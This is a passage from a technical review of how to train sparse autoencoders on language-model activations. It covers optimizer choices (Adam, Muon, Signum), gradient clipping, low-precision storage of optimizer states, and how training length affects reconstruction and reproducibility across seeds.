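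The table gives the effect on one step, and the effect on a whole run can be much smaller. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, followed the output weights for a token that occurs only four times in the training text of a small language model. Using the gradients from a run with ε = 10⁻⁸, Kyo calculated how far these weights would have moved with ε = 10⁻⁴. In real runs with ε = 10⁻⁴, the weights moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as predicted. At ε = 10⁻⁵, they moved 3.2 to 3.7 times as far as predicted, just within the factor-of-four error that Kyo had decided to tolerate.

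One likely reason is that weights that have moved too little remain far from a good value, so later gradients keep pushing them the same way. A rare latent may also catch up this way if it fires often enough. Kyo tested a single row of weights in one family of models, and the increases in ε were far larger than the difference between OpenAI's value and the default. The experiment is therefore a reason not to use the table to predict how much a latent will learn, but it does not show that a large ε is harmless.

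### Gradient clipping

Clipping limits the effect of an unusual batch. If the length of the gradient over all weights exceeds a threshold, the program scales the gradient down to that threshold. Gao and colleagues found this necessary on GPT-4 to prevent instability and divergence at higher learning rates, but did not use it on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected L(C) but not L(N). This fits their finding that the best learning rate is about four times higher for L(C) than for L(N), because runs to convergence use lower rates, at which training is presumably stable without clipping.

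Adam cancels a uniform rescaling of the gradients, but clipping scales batches by different amounts, so a batch with an extreme gradient counts for less in Adam's averages. If a rare latent fires in such a batch, clipping barely reduces its update, because its m and √v shrink together, unless the smaller gradient brings √v closer to ε.

Published thresholds for gradient clipping are hard to interpret without the scale of the inputs. Anthropic clips the gradient to a length of 1, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses 0.75 with batches of 32,512. With d = 768, inputs of length √d and an error half as long as the input, noise alone would give the decoder gradient a length of about 4 at Anthropic's batch size, so a threshold of 1 would take effect at almost every step. With inputs of length 1 and batches of 131,072 tokens, noise would give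 it a length of about 0.002, and the same threshold would do nothing after the first part of training. A team that adopts a threshold should therefore log how often it takes effect.

Zheng and colleagues clipped each embedding's gradient separately because a few large gradients dominate the total norm. Their threshold grows with the norm of the embedding and with the number of times its category occurs in the batch. With this method they raised the batch size from about 1,000 to 128,000 without losing accuracy, and cut one training run from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A sparse autoencoder could use the same scheme with latents in place of categories.

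At large scale, OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents very occasionally became undefined, a problem that clipping does not fix. The team set the loss to zero in those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

### Averaging the weights

The moving average of the weights, which let OpenAI use slightly higher learning rates, is the mildest of its stabilizing measures. After each step, the program updates a second copy of the autoencoder:

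w̄ₜ = 0.999·w̄ₜ₋₁ + 0.001·wₜ

and corrects it for its start at zero, much as Adam does. The average has no influence on training itself. Gao and colleagues found no substantial benefit from tuning the coefficient.

The amount of smoothing depends on the batch size. With OpenAI's batches, the average covers about 131 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens fires about 131 times in that period, so the average can cancel much of its noise. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the latent fires only about four times in the averaging period, and the same coefficient cancels much less of the noise. Averaging over 131 million tokens at this smaller batch size would require a coefficient of about 0.99997.

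A long average of the weights also lags while they are still improving quickly. Gao and colleagues found that in the early steps, the averaged autoencoder was generally worse than the current one despite the correction. For L(C), where many runs stop early, they evaluated both on validation data and used the lower of the two losses.

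## Replacing Adam and compressing its stored averages

Adam stores two running averages for every weight. As 32-bit numbers, they take up twice as much memory as the weights. For a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304, the two averages need 39 GB, about half of an H100's memory. Anyone who wants a wider dictionary on the same hardware can switch to an optimizer that stores less, or keep Adam and store its averages with fewer bits. The evidence is much stronger for the second option.

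### Muon and Signum

Signum keeps one running average of the gradient and uses only its sign, so every weight moves by exactly η. Muon also keeps one average, but it treats the averages for a whole weight matrix as a unit. If G is the gradient of the matrix W and μ the momentum constant, the update is:

Mₜ = μ·Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Mₜ = U Σ Vᵀ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η·U Vᵀ

The second line is the singular value decomposition of M, which splits it into separate patterns of change. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each pattern. Muon orthogonalizes M by setting all these strengths to 1, so a pattern that was a hundred times weaker than the dominant one changes the weights just as much.

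Computing this decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. It scales M until no strength exceeds 1 and then applies the following formula several times, usually five:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

*Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) used a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 on its language models. Each application turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Over five applications, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, and a strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70. The results are close enough to each other, though not exactly 1.

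The formula also determines how learning rates for Muon and Adam compare. A dictionary has more latents (n) than input dimensions (d), so U Vᵀ has d singular values of 1 and n·d entries, and the root mean square of an entry is 1/√n. At learning rate η, Muon therefore moves a typical weight by η/√n, while Adam moves it by about η. This makes published rates for Muon look very high. In experiments on small networks, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) set Muon's rate 80 times higher than Adam's. Some implementations also multiply Muon's update by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix.

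Without an extra shape factor, Muon's typical step already shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, as it would under OpenAI's inverse square root rule for the learning rate. Going from 16,384 latents to a million at the same learning rate η makes the step eight times smaller, and applying OpenAI's rule as well would make it 64 times smaller. These figures come from algebra alone, and there appears to be no published test of Muon across dictionary widths.

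### A fivefold speedup on bilinear autoencoders

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) make the strongest published claim for training dictionaries with Muon. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, they report that Muon significantly outperformed Adam and sometimes converged up to five times faster. They used a constant learning rate of 0.03 and a momentum constant of 0.95, and warmed up the sparsity penalty over 256 steps.

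Dooms and colleagues make the claim in one sentence. They show no training curve for Adam and do not say which learning rates they tried for it, so we cannot tell how well they tuned the baseline. They also describe their results as robust across the variations they tested, but the appendix they cite only repeats the experiment with the same settings on two more language models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. It does not show how sensitive Muon is to its learning rate.

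Unlike the sparse autoencoders discussed so far, a bilinear autoencoder also has latents that are quadratic functions of the input, zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. It reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two input coordinates, instead of x. Its encoder and decoder share weights. Most importantly, no activation function sets latents to zero, so every latent can still receive a gradient from every token, even though the penalty favors latents whose activity is concentrated on few tokens.

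The main difficulty in ordinary dictionaries is that latents fire rarely, and Muon handles this differently from Adam. If mᵢ is the row of M that belongs to the encoder direction of latent i, its row in the update is

mᵢ (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

The second factor is the same for all latents, so Muon evens out directions in the input space but doesn't rescale each latent separately. Over a long run under Muon, a latent that fires in one batch out of 128 would move roughly 1/128 as far as one that fires in every batch, compared with about a twelfth as far under Adam.

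Such rare latents would therefore learn about ten times more slowly under Muon than under Adam, but they would avoid the large jumps that Adam makes after a latent has been inactive for a long time. Whether more or fewer of them would die has to be tested experimentally, and bilinear autoencoders can't be used for that test.

The runs were also short, at 2,048 steps of 8,192 tokens each. That comes to 16.8 million tokens, although the paper gives about 8 million. An optimizer that is faster early in training may not stay ahead. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that, on a small digit-recognition network, Muon lowered the loss fastest at first but kept oscillating after roughly 400 steps, while Adam continued to improve. Starting with Muon and switching to Adam at step 40 gave a lower training loss than Adam alone.

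Experiments with carefully tuned baselines also suggest caution about replacing Adam. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, compared optimizers on approximating a matrix by the product of two thin matrices. Training a dictionary is a related problem, since a dictionary approximates a matrix of inputs by the product of its activations and decoder directions. Muon did not consistently beat AdamW, a variant of Adam, and several of its reported advantages depended on the hyperparameters. For language models with 1.2 billion parameters, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the speedups of newer optimizers shrank to 1.1 times when the baseline was well tuned.

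Fewer steps do not necessarily take less time, either. If a program computes all matrix products densely, five rounds of Muon's formula for the encoder and decoder take about 4d/B times as many operations as the rest of the step. With d = 2,304, that is more than twice as many at 4,096 tokens per batch, but 7% as many at 131,072.

### Sign-based updates at EleutherAI

EleutherAI's sparsify library includes Muon and Signum, but EleutherAI does not mention a choice of optimizer in the documentation or give learning rates for them. The library's developers have said informally that both produce fewer dead latents and cut training time by about half. There appears to be no published comparison with Adam on ordinary sparse autoencoders to support this.

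The closest evidence comes from Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They trained dictionaries whose activations can only be 0 or 1, along with ordinary TopK dictionaries. With Adam, nearly all latents of the binary autoencoders went unused, so the team trained these with Signum instead. They also used Signum for all dictionaries on the larger of their two language models, SmolLM2 1.7B. The settings were:

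| | Adam | Signum |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, autoencoders | 5 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Learning rate, transcoders | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Schedule | 1,000 warmup steps, linear | constant |
| Constants | β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 | momentum 0.95 |

The learning rates are high because the batches held 1,048,576 tokens. The square-root rule would scale a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 4,096 tokens to 3.2 × 10⁻³ at this batch size.

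For the binary autoencoders, the optimizer, learning rate and schedule all changed at once, so the lower rate might have prevented the collapse even with Adam. The change of optimizer also complicates the paper's comparison between binary and ordinary autoencoders on the smaller model, because the two used different optimizers.

Quirke and colleagues used a schedule-free version of Signum, in which the momentum constant averages the weights, much like the moving average OpenAI used. In standard Signum, the running average of the gradient keeps its sign long after a latent has fired, so a rare latent that fires once in 128 batches would move by 128η per firing, compared with 11η under Adam. In the schedule-free version, a latent moves by η in each batch in which it fires and does not move when it has no gradient. A team that switches to Signum should check which version its software uses.

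*SplInterp* (2025) describes another alternative that updates the encoder by gradient steps but solves for the decoder directly. With the activations held fixed, the best decoder is the solution to a least-squares problem, so finding it requires no learning rate. The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used at most 10,000 activation vectors and 4,096 latents. Solving for the decoder generally requires an n × n matrix for n latents, which would have about a trillion entries for a million latents.

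### Storing Adam's averages with fewer bits

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a research note by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire that has not been peer reviewed, tests how much numerical precision dictionary training needs. It compares eleven recipes on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, mostly using BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents and k = 100, trained on 500 million tokens. All runs used Adam with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and batches of 4,096 tokens.

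The recipes reduce the precision of the weights, the matrix products or Adam's averages. They use bf16 (a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits), 8-bit floating-point numbers (fp8), and 8-bit and 4-bit integer codes (int8 and int4). For Gemma, the table gives the reconstruction error on the first token of each text, divided by the full-precision dictionary's error on the same tokens.

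| Weights and matrix products | Adam's averages | Relative error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| full precision | 32-bit | 1.00 | 3 |
| fp8 products, one scale per matrix | 16-bit or wider | 0.98 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | 32-bit | 0.99 | 1 |
| fp8 products, one scale per row | 16-bit or wider | 1.03 | 1 |
| the same, with a more precise gradient | 16-bit or wider | 1.05 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | bf16 | 1.22 | 1 |
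| bf16 weights | int8, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | int8 | 23.5 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | int4 | 24.4 | 3 |
| fp8 products, one scale per row | int8 | 30.9 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | fp8 | 65.7 | 3 |

In the Goodfire experiments, low-precision weights and matrix products add almost no error. All the large errors come from storing Adam's averages in 8 bits or fewer. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) had already reported that Gated autoencoders on an earlier Gemma model gave better results with bf16 weights and 32-bit biases than with 32-bit numbers throughout.

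The table's reassuring results have weaker support, because five of those recipes were run only once. The write-up is also inconsistent about the number of runs. According to the appendix, every setting had three seeds. Eleven recipes with two models and three seeds would make 66 dictionaries, but the total given in the text is 72. These gaps matter little for a 23-fold difference, but they make it hard to tell whether storing the averages in bf16 really increases the error by 22%.

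The tokens in this test are also unusual, because activations at the start of a text are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones on Gemma and 55 times on Qwen, and they were left out of the training data. The test therefore measures how well a dictionary extrapolates to large inputs absent from its training data. Exclusion from training did not cause the failure by itself, since another excluded class, with activations shorter than usual, had 0.94 to 1.24 times the full-precision error under all eleven recipes. With int8 averages, the error at the start of a text rose 23.5-fold on Gemma but only 5.6-fold on Qwen, where the activations are larger, so size does not predict how severe the failure is. None of the runs included these tokens in training, so it is unknown whether doing so would remove the problem.

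The same dictionaries lost little performance on ordinary tasks. chanind-goodfire trained probes, simple classifiers that read one, two or five latents, on 113 tasks and scored them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Full-precision runs with different seeds varied by 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen. Storing the averages in int8 lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, well within the seed variation. Int4 lowered it by 0.0055 and 0.0082. The int4 drop on Gemma is no larger than the seed variation, but it was consistent enough across tasks to be statistically significant. Int8 also did no clear harm in a test of whether changing latents changes the language model's behaviour as intended.

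Probing can miss small effects, however. The probing scores of two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084, mostly because of how the probes were fitted. Scores were more reproducible for Matryoshka autoencoders, where int8 averages made a detectable difference of 0.0061. With int8 averages, these autoencoders' error at the start of a text was 43 times that with full precision.

### Stochastic rounding

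Part of the problem with storing Adam's averages in few bits follows from its update rule. With β2 = 0.999, the average of squared gradients can fall by at most 0.1% in one step. If the values a format can store lie 1% apart, rounding to the nearest one undoes every decrease. The average can still rise if a squared gradient is more than six times as large as the average. After one large gradient, the average may therefore stay too high, and since Adam divides by the average's square root, later steps are too small.

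Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring values at random. A number x between a and b becomes

b with probability (x − a)/(b − a), and a otherwise

so the result is correct on average. In the example, the new average lies a tenth of the way towards the next lower value and moves there one time in ten. After ten steps it has fallen by about 1%, as it should. The price is some random noise in the average.

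In the Goodfire runs, this change cut the error with int8 averages from 23.5 to 2.1 times the full-precision level. It needed no extra memory and made each step 1.6% slower. On the Matryoshka dictionaries, it removed 99% of the excess error.

The derivation doesn't explain why storing the average in bf16 did little harm. Values in bf16 lie 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so the average would get stuck there too. Eight-bit formats usually store numbers in blocks with a common scale, and one large entry makes the steps between the small ones in its block coarser. This may do more harm than the stuck average, but it doesn't explain why int4, with only 16 possible values, did about as well as int8. Lowering β2 to 0.99 would let the average fall by up to 1% per step and might make stochastic rounding less necessary, but the study did not vary β2.

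### The threshold of a JumpReLU autoencoder

Low precision caused a different failure in JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for every latent. Three dictionaries used the same data and the same sparsity coefficient λ, which was meant to produce an L0 of 100:

| Adam's averages | L0 after training |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17.3 |
| int8 | 69.8 |
| int8, stochastic rounding | 86.3 |

The discrepancy was not visible in the training loss. The three dictionaries differ too much in sparsity for their reconstruction errors to be comparable, so the study could not determine how precision affects reconstruction in this architecture.

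To find the cause, chanind-goodfire measured how far the thresholds moved in each step. They moved by 1.041 times the learning rate with full-precision averages and by 0.078 times with int8, about one-thirteenth as far. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a threshold that rose at every step would gain 0.31 over 1,000 steps with full precision and 0.02 with int8. The thresholds start at 0.1, so with int8 they stay low for much longer and let too many latents through.

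Storing the averages in full precision for the thresholds alone largely solved the problem. In shorter runs with only one seed, L0 was 27 with this fix, 20 with full precision throughout and 331 with int8 throughout. The fix takes only 8 bytes per latent, compared with thousands for the encoder and decoder directions. Averages that cannot fall don't fully explain the problem. If they did, stochastic rounding should have helped, but L0 ended up even further from the full-precision value with it.

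### Twelve dictionaries of different widths and training lengths

A further experiment varied the number of latents and training tokens while keeping bf16 weights and int8 averages. Probing scores barely changed: all twelve lay between 0.775 and 0.792, a range smaller than the 0.028 that the benchmark could reliably detect. The error at the start of a text, divided by the same dictionary's error on ordinary tokens, varied 690-fold:

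| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 33.4 | 147 |
| 131,072 | 19.8 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 568 |
| 524,288 | 270 | 304 | 5,508 | 2,286 |

Ten of the twelve cells come from a single run, including the one with the highest error. The grid contains no full-precision dictionaries, so it cannot show how much of the increase is due to int8. Some of the increase has another cause, since the same ratio rose from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17.3 at 131,072 in separate full-precision runs.

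The learning rate may have contributed to the rise with width. The study lists 3 × 10⁻⁴ as its only rate, whereas OpenAI's rule would make the rate for 524,288 latents a quarter of the rate for 32,768, so the wide dictionaries may have trained at too high a rate. Repeating the experiment at the largest width with a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ would test this.

chanind-goodfire argues that the comparison of the eleven recipes should hold for wider dictionaries because probing scores stay flat as width increases. But probing is the measure that missed the failure in the first place. The measure that detected it changes greatly with width, so the twofold error with stochastic rounding could be larger in a dictionary of a million latents.

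### Fitting a million latents on one processor

With 262,144 latents, storing the weights in bf16 and the averages in int8 reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. These savings appeared only after the fix of a bug that had converted the largest table of activations to 32 bits. The conversion happened because a few small quantities, such as biases, had been kept in full precision for safety and were then combined with that table.

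Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halves memory again, but makes each step take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. With both measures, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents trained on a single H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B. The run lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that such a dictionary fits in memory but too short to judge its quality. Training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours at the measured speed.

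The study recommends int8 averages with stochastic rounding, but bf16 averages would probably fit at this width too. Without the language model, bf16 needed 54.4 GiB and int8 needed 45.5 GiB. Gemma adds about 11 GiB, which would bring the bf16 total to roughly 65 of the 79 GiB available. In the tests with 32,768 latents, bf16 averages also had lower error on large inputs, so int8 is worth the risk only when the 9 GiB it saves are needed. The int4 format doesn't help here because the software temporarily expands both averages to 32 bits during each update and needs 77.3 GiB.

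Muon or Signum with one bf16 average per weight would store as many bytes as Adam with two int8 averages. At a momentum of 0.95, their average of the gradient changes by about 5% per step, much faster than Adam's average of squared gradients, so rounding should be less of a problem. No published dictionary experiment has tried this combination.

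## How long to train: reconstruction, probing and reproducibility

### Tokens to convergence

Wider dictionaries need more tokens before their reconstruction error settles, but fewer tokens per latent. In the runs trained to convergence for L(N), Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary with 64 times as many latents therefore needs about 12 times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and 15 times as many for GPT-4. If k stays the same, the average latent is active on about a fifth as many tokens over the whole run.

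Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would approach zero. They allow that the exponent could be very slightly below 1, since an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their initialization would already be optimal before training, but they doubt that this matters at realistic sizes.

The average latent is far from this limit. If a dictionary of 65,536 latents with k = 32 converges after 2 billion tokens, which is within the range of OpenAI's sweep, its average latent is active on about 980,000 of them. If the n^0.6 trend continued to 16.8 million latents, the average latent would still be active on about 106,000 tokens. But a latent that fires a thousandth as often would be active on only about 106, which is very few for estimating a direction with hundreds of coordinates. Such latents barely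 affect the average error, so the error can stop falling long before these latents have converged.

Gao and colleagues warn that the number of tokens also depends on the learning rate. Under their inverse square root rule, a dictionary 64 times as wide trains at an eighth of the rate for about 12 times as many steps. The distance its weights can move is proportional to the rate times the number of steps, so it grows by a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the extra training may therefore make up for the lower rate, and the exponent would probably differ for a team that widens its dictionary at a fixed rate.

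### From 5 million activations to 500 million

Early dictionaries used much less training data than recent ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained on 5 to 50 million stored activation vectors for one to three epochs (passes over the same data). They trained the dictionaries in their main interpretability comparison for ten epochs. They used Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻³, and a typical run took less than an hour on one A40 GPU. Recent comparisons, such as Goodfire's study of numerical precision, often use 500 million tokens.

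Wider dictionaries explain a good part of the increase. Cunningham and colleagues used 20 million activations when they compared dictionary sizes on Pythia-70M, where a dictionary twice as wide as the activations has 1,024 latents. If OpenAI's trend held for such small ReLU dictionaries, the equivalent for 65,536 latents would be about 240 million activations.

All these figures concern reconstruction. Two recent studies examined whether the latents settle as quickly, but one lengthened training by repeating the data and the other by adding new data.

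### Agreement between seeds on a small arithmetic network

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with d = 128. The reconstruction loss stopped falling by epoch 20. At that stage, the decoder directions from different seeds were no more alike than those of random dictionaries. With TopK autoencoders, their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

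The measure is mean maximum cosine similarity. For each decoder direction in one dictionary, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other, and then averages these values. Random dictionaries don't score zero, because the best of many random matches is always somewhat similar. For n random directions in d dimensions, the expected score is at most about

√(2 ln n / d)

Liu calculated the random score more exactly, to within 0.03% of simulated values. The final score of 0.73 was 2.44 times the random score, so the random score was about 0.30.

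Liu repeated the test on Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, the dictionary widths ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. With enough training, dictionaries of every width reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score, although those above a certain width had appeared unstable after shorter training. When every width is trained on the same number of tokens, insufficient training can therefore look like an effect of width.

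The actual similarity was lower on Pythia than on the arithmetic network. The Pythia multiples are higher than the arithmetic network's 2.44 because they start from a lower random score. The effective rank cannot exceed d = 1,024, so the widest dictionary had at most 10,240 latents. By the formula above, the random score was at most 0.13, and 4.7 times that is about 0.63.

Agreement between seeds can also rise for the wrong reason. When Liu resampled dead neurons, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below its level in training without resampling. A resampling method that points dead latents at poorly reconstructed inputs could cause this jump, because different seeds may pick the same inputs.

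*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay on stored activations. The loss looked settled while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random score. Longer training raised the similarity, but scores on tests of whether matched latents fire on the same inputs and have the same effects lagged behind, so latents can have similar decoder directions before they behave alike.

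### More data on three language models

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They used activations from Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and tested four architectures (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) at widths of 16,384 and 65,536 latents (only the larger for Qwen). The smaller sets were random samples from the same stream of text, and training used each sampled activation only once.

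Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token result after far fewer tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents and k = 80 on Gemma, loss recovered was 97.9% at 5 million tokens, 98.5% at both 25 and 50 million, and 98.7% at 500 million. These differences look small partly because loss recovered is a lenient measure. The unrecovered loss was 2.1% at 5 million tokens and 1.3% at 500 million, so the dictionary from the shorter run damaged the model's predictions about 1.6 times as much. At 50 million tokens, the damage was only about 15% greater than at 500 million.

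Probing accuracy showed no steady trend as the training data increased. For the same dictionary, probes that read a single latent had accuracies of 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765, in order of increasing data. Averaged over the ReLU dictionaries on Gemma, accuracy was 0.018 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, a statistically significant difference. Averaged over the BatchTopK dictionaries, it was 0.022 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

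These flat scores may reflect the test more than the dictionaries. *SAEBench*, the suite Ghosh and colleagues used, also includes two scores based on removing latents, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that both are too unreliable for evaluating dictionaries. He also found that the other scores he audited are noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed. He used one seed per architecture when comparing architectures over the course of training, so he could not fully separate noise in the scores from real changes in the dictionaries.

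*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that trained dictionaries scored only slightly higher on sparse probing (0.72) than versions with random latent directions or random activation patterns (0.69). If the range is similar on Gemma, a difference of 0.018 would be more than half of the gain from training. Probing scores also barely changed across Goodfire's grid of widths and training lengths.

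By contrast, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that probe loss improved throughout training on several GPT-4 dictionaries. For each of 61 tasks, they trained a separate classifier on each latent and recorded the lowest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy changes with a classifier's confidence even when its accuracy does not, so it may be more sensitive than accuracy to small improvements.

More data also worsened feature absorption, a known defect in which the latent for a general concept fails to fire in certain cases because a more specific latent fires instead. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, the ReLU dictionaries on Gemma scored on average 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million.

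### How many latents match the reference

Ghosh and colleagues counted shared latents using Paulo and Belrose's test, with the same similarity threshold of 0.7. The table gives the percentage of latents that each dictionary shared with its 500-million-token reference.

| Model and architecture | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
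| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |

The share rises in every row and has not levelled off by 50 million tokens, although loss recovered nearly has. The low shares at 5 million tokens don't mean that the dictionaries were unrelated. For BatchTopK on Gemma, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45.

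This measures agreement with a longer run, not agreement between seeds. The comparison does not include a second 500-million-token run with a different seed. If two full-length BatchTopK runs on Gemma shared only about 42% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose's two seeds did on Pythia-160M, then the 29% at 50 million tokens would be most of the agreement that any independent run could reach.

The short and long runs may also have started from the same random weights. Of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, two (latents 2782 and 1507) have the same index in both dictionaries. If the starting weights were independent, each pair would have about a 1 in 16,384 chance of sharing an index, even at the smaller width. A shared start makes matches easier because latents that have barely moved still resemble each other. In ReLU dictionaries, latents that died early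 in both runs could count as shared, which might explain why ReLU scores so much higher at 5 million tokens.

The choice of data had a larger effect on reconstruction than its amount. Ghosh and colleagues also selected activations by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already chosen. For BatchTopK on Gemma at 5 million tokens, loss recovered was 2.3 percentage points lower with this method than with random sampling, which was 0.7 points below the full data. The method favours long vectors, and those it selected were on average 29% longer than normal. In the dictionary with k = 80, L0 on ordinary text also fell to 51, so part of the drop in loss recovered came from having fewer active latents.

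### More passes or more new data

Extra passes and new data both give the optimizer more steps, but only new data adds examples. This matters most for rare latents. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about five times in 5 million activations. After 100 passes, its latent has received about 500 gradients from the same five examples. Two seeds could then agree on a direction that fits those five well but fits new ones badly, so agreement between seeds that share a stored dataset needs to be checked on unseen text.

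This problem hardly arises on the arithmetic network. If the network takes two numbers as input, as is usual for such tasks, there are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, so repeating them does not leave out rare cases that more data would contain. The long climb Liu reports is therefore good evidence that the latents can take far longer to settle than the loss because of optimization alone. It is weaker evidence about how many tokens it takes to train a language model's dictionary.

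Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of new data and say they held the number of optimization steps constant, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their description. At their batch size of 2,048 tokens, using each activation once gives about 244,000 steps for the reference but only 2,441 for the smallest budget. Keeping 244,000 steps for the smallest budget would require either batches of about 20 tokens or using each activation 100 times.

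The penalty λ was supposed to rise over 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,441 steps would have ended with λ at about half its intended value. Among the full-length ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Gemma, halving λ from 0.06 to 0.03 raised L0 from 84 to 271. But the 5-million-token dictionary with λ = 0.06 had an L0 of 83. Its penalty had evidently reached full strength, so the run had either more steps or a shorter warmup. Without knowing which, we cannot attribute the rise in shared latents to more data rather than more training.

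A clean test would compare training on 50 million activations ten times with training on 500 million once, using the same batch size and schedule, and two seeds for each. If agreement between seeds on new text were equal in both conditions, the number of steps would matter rather than the variety of data. If agreement were higher with 500 million activations, the variety of data would matter too.

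### Longer runs and the learning-rate schedule

A run's length also determines when its learning rate falls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a typical recipe of 20,000 steps, with warmup over the first 1,000 and linear decay to zero over the last 4,000. If the same recipe were scaled to 200,000 steps, decay would begin at step 160,000. A snapshot of the long run at step 20,000 would be taken at the full learning rate and would probably look worse than a completed short run. Measuring agreement at snapshots can therefore exaggerate how much training is needed.

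Comparing completed runs avoids this problem, but the length of the decay then varies with the length of the run. If decay covers the last 20% of training, it lasts 100 million tokens in a run of 500 million and 1 million in a run of 5 million. A latent that fires once in a million tokens gets about 100 gradients during the longer decay, whose noise can partly cancel, but only about one during the shorter decay. The longer run therefore improves rare latents both by training them more at the full learning rate and by giving them more time to settle during decay.

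A fair comparison of short and long training runs would tune the peak learning rate separately for each length. In OpenAI's experiments, the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited budget, so a rate tuned for one length handicaps the other.

This need not be expensive. A single run could hold its learning rate constant for 400 million tokens, saving checkpoints at 4, 20, 40 and 400 million. Training could then continue from each checkpoint for a quarter as many tokens while the learning rate decays. This would produce completed runs of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, using 516 million in total. Two seeds at three learning rates would make six such sets. At Karvonen's price for dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, all six sets together would cost about $3.

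### Stopping when the loss is flat

Once the loss curve is flat, further training will do little for reconstruction. This is a sensible place to stop for someone who needs only an accurate reconstruction, and on Gemma it came at around 50 million tokens. But a flat curve is little evidence that the latents are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries on artificial data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. A flat curve also doesn't show whether another run would find the same latents. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries on Pythia-160M both explained 90% of the variance at an L0 of 32, but their agreement between seeds was only 0.78 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement.

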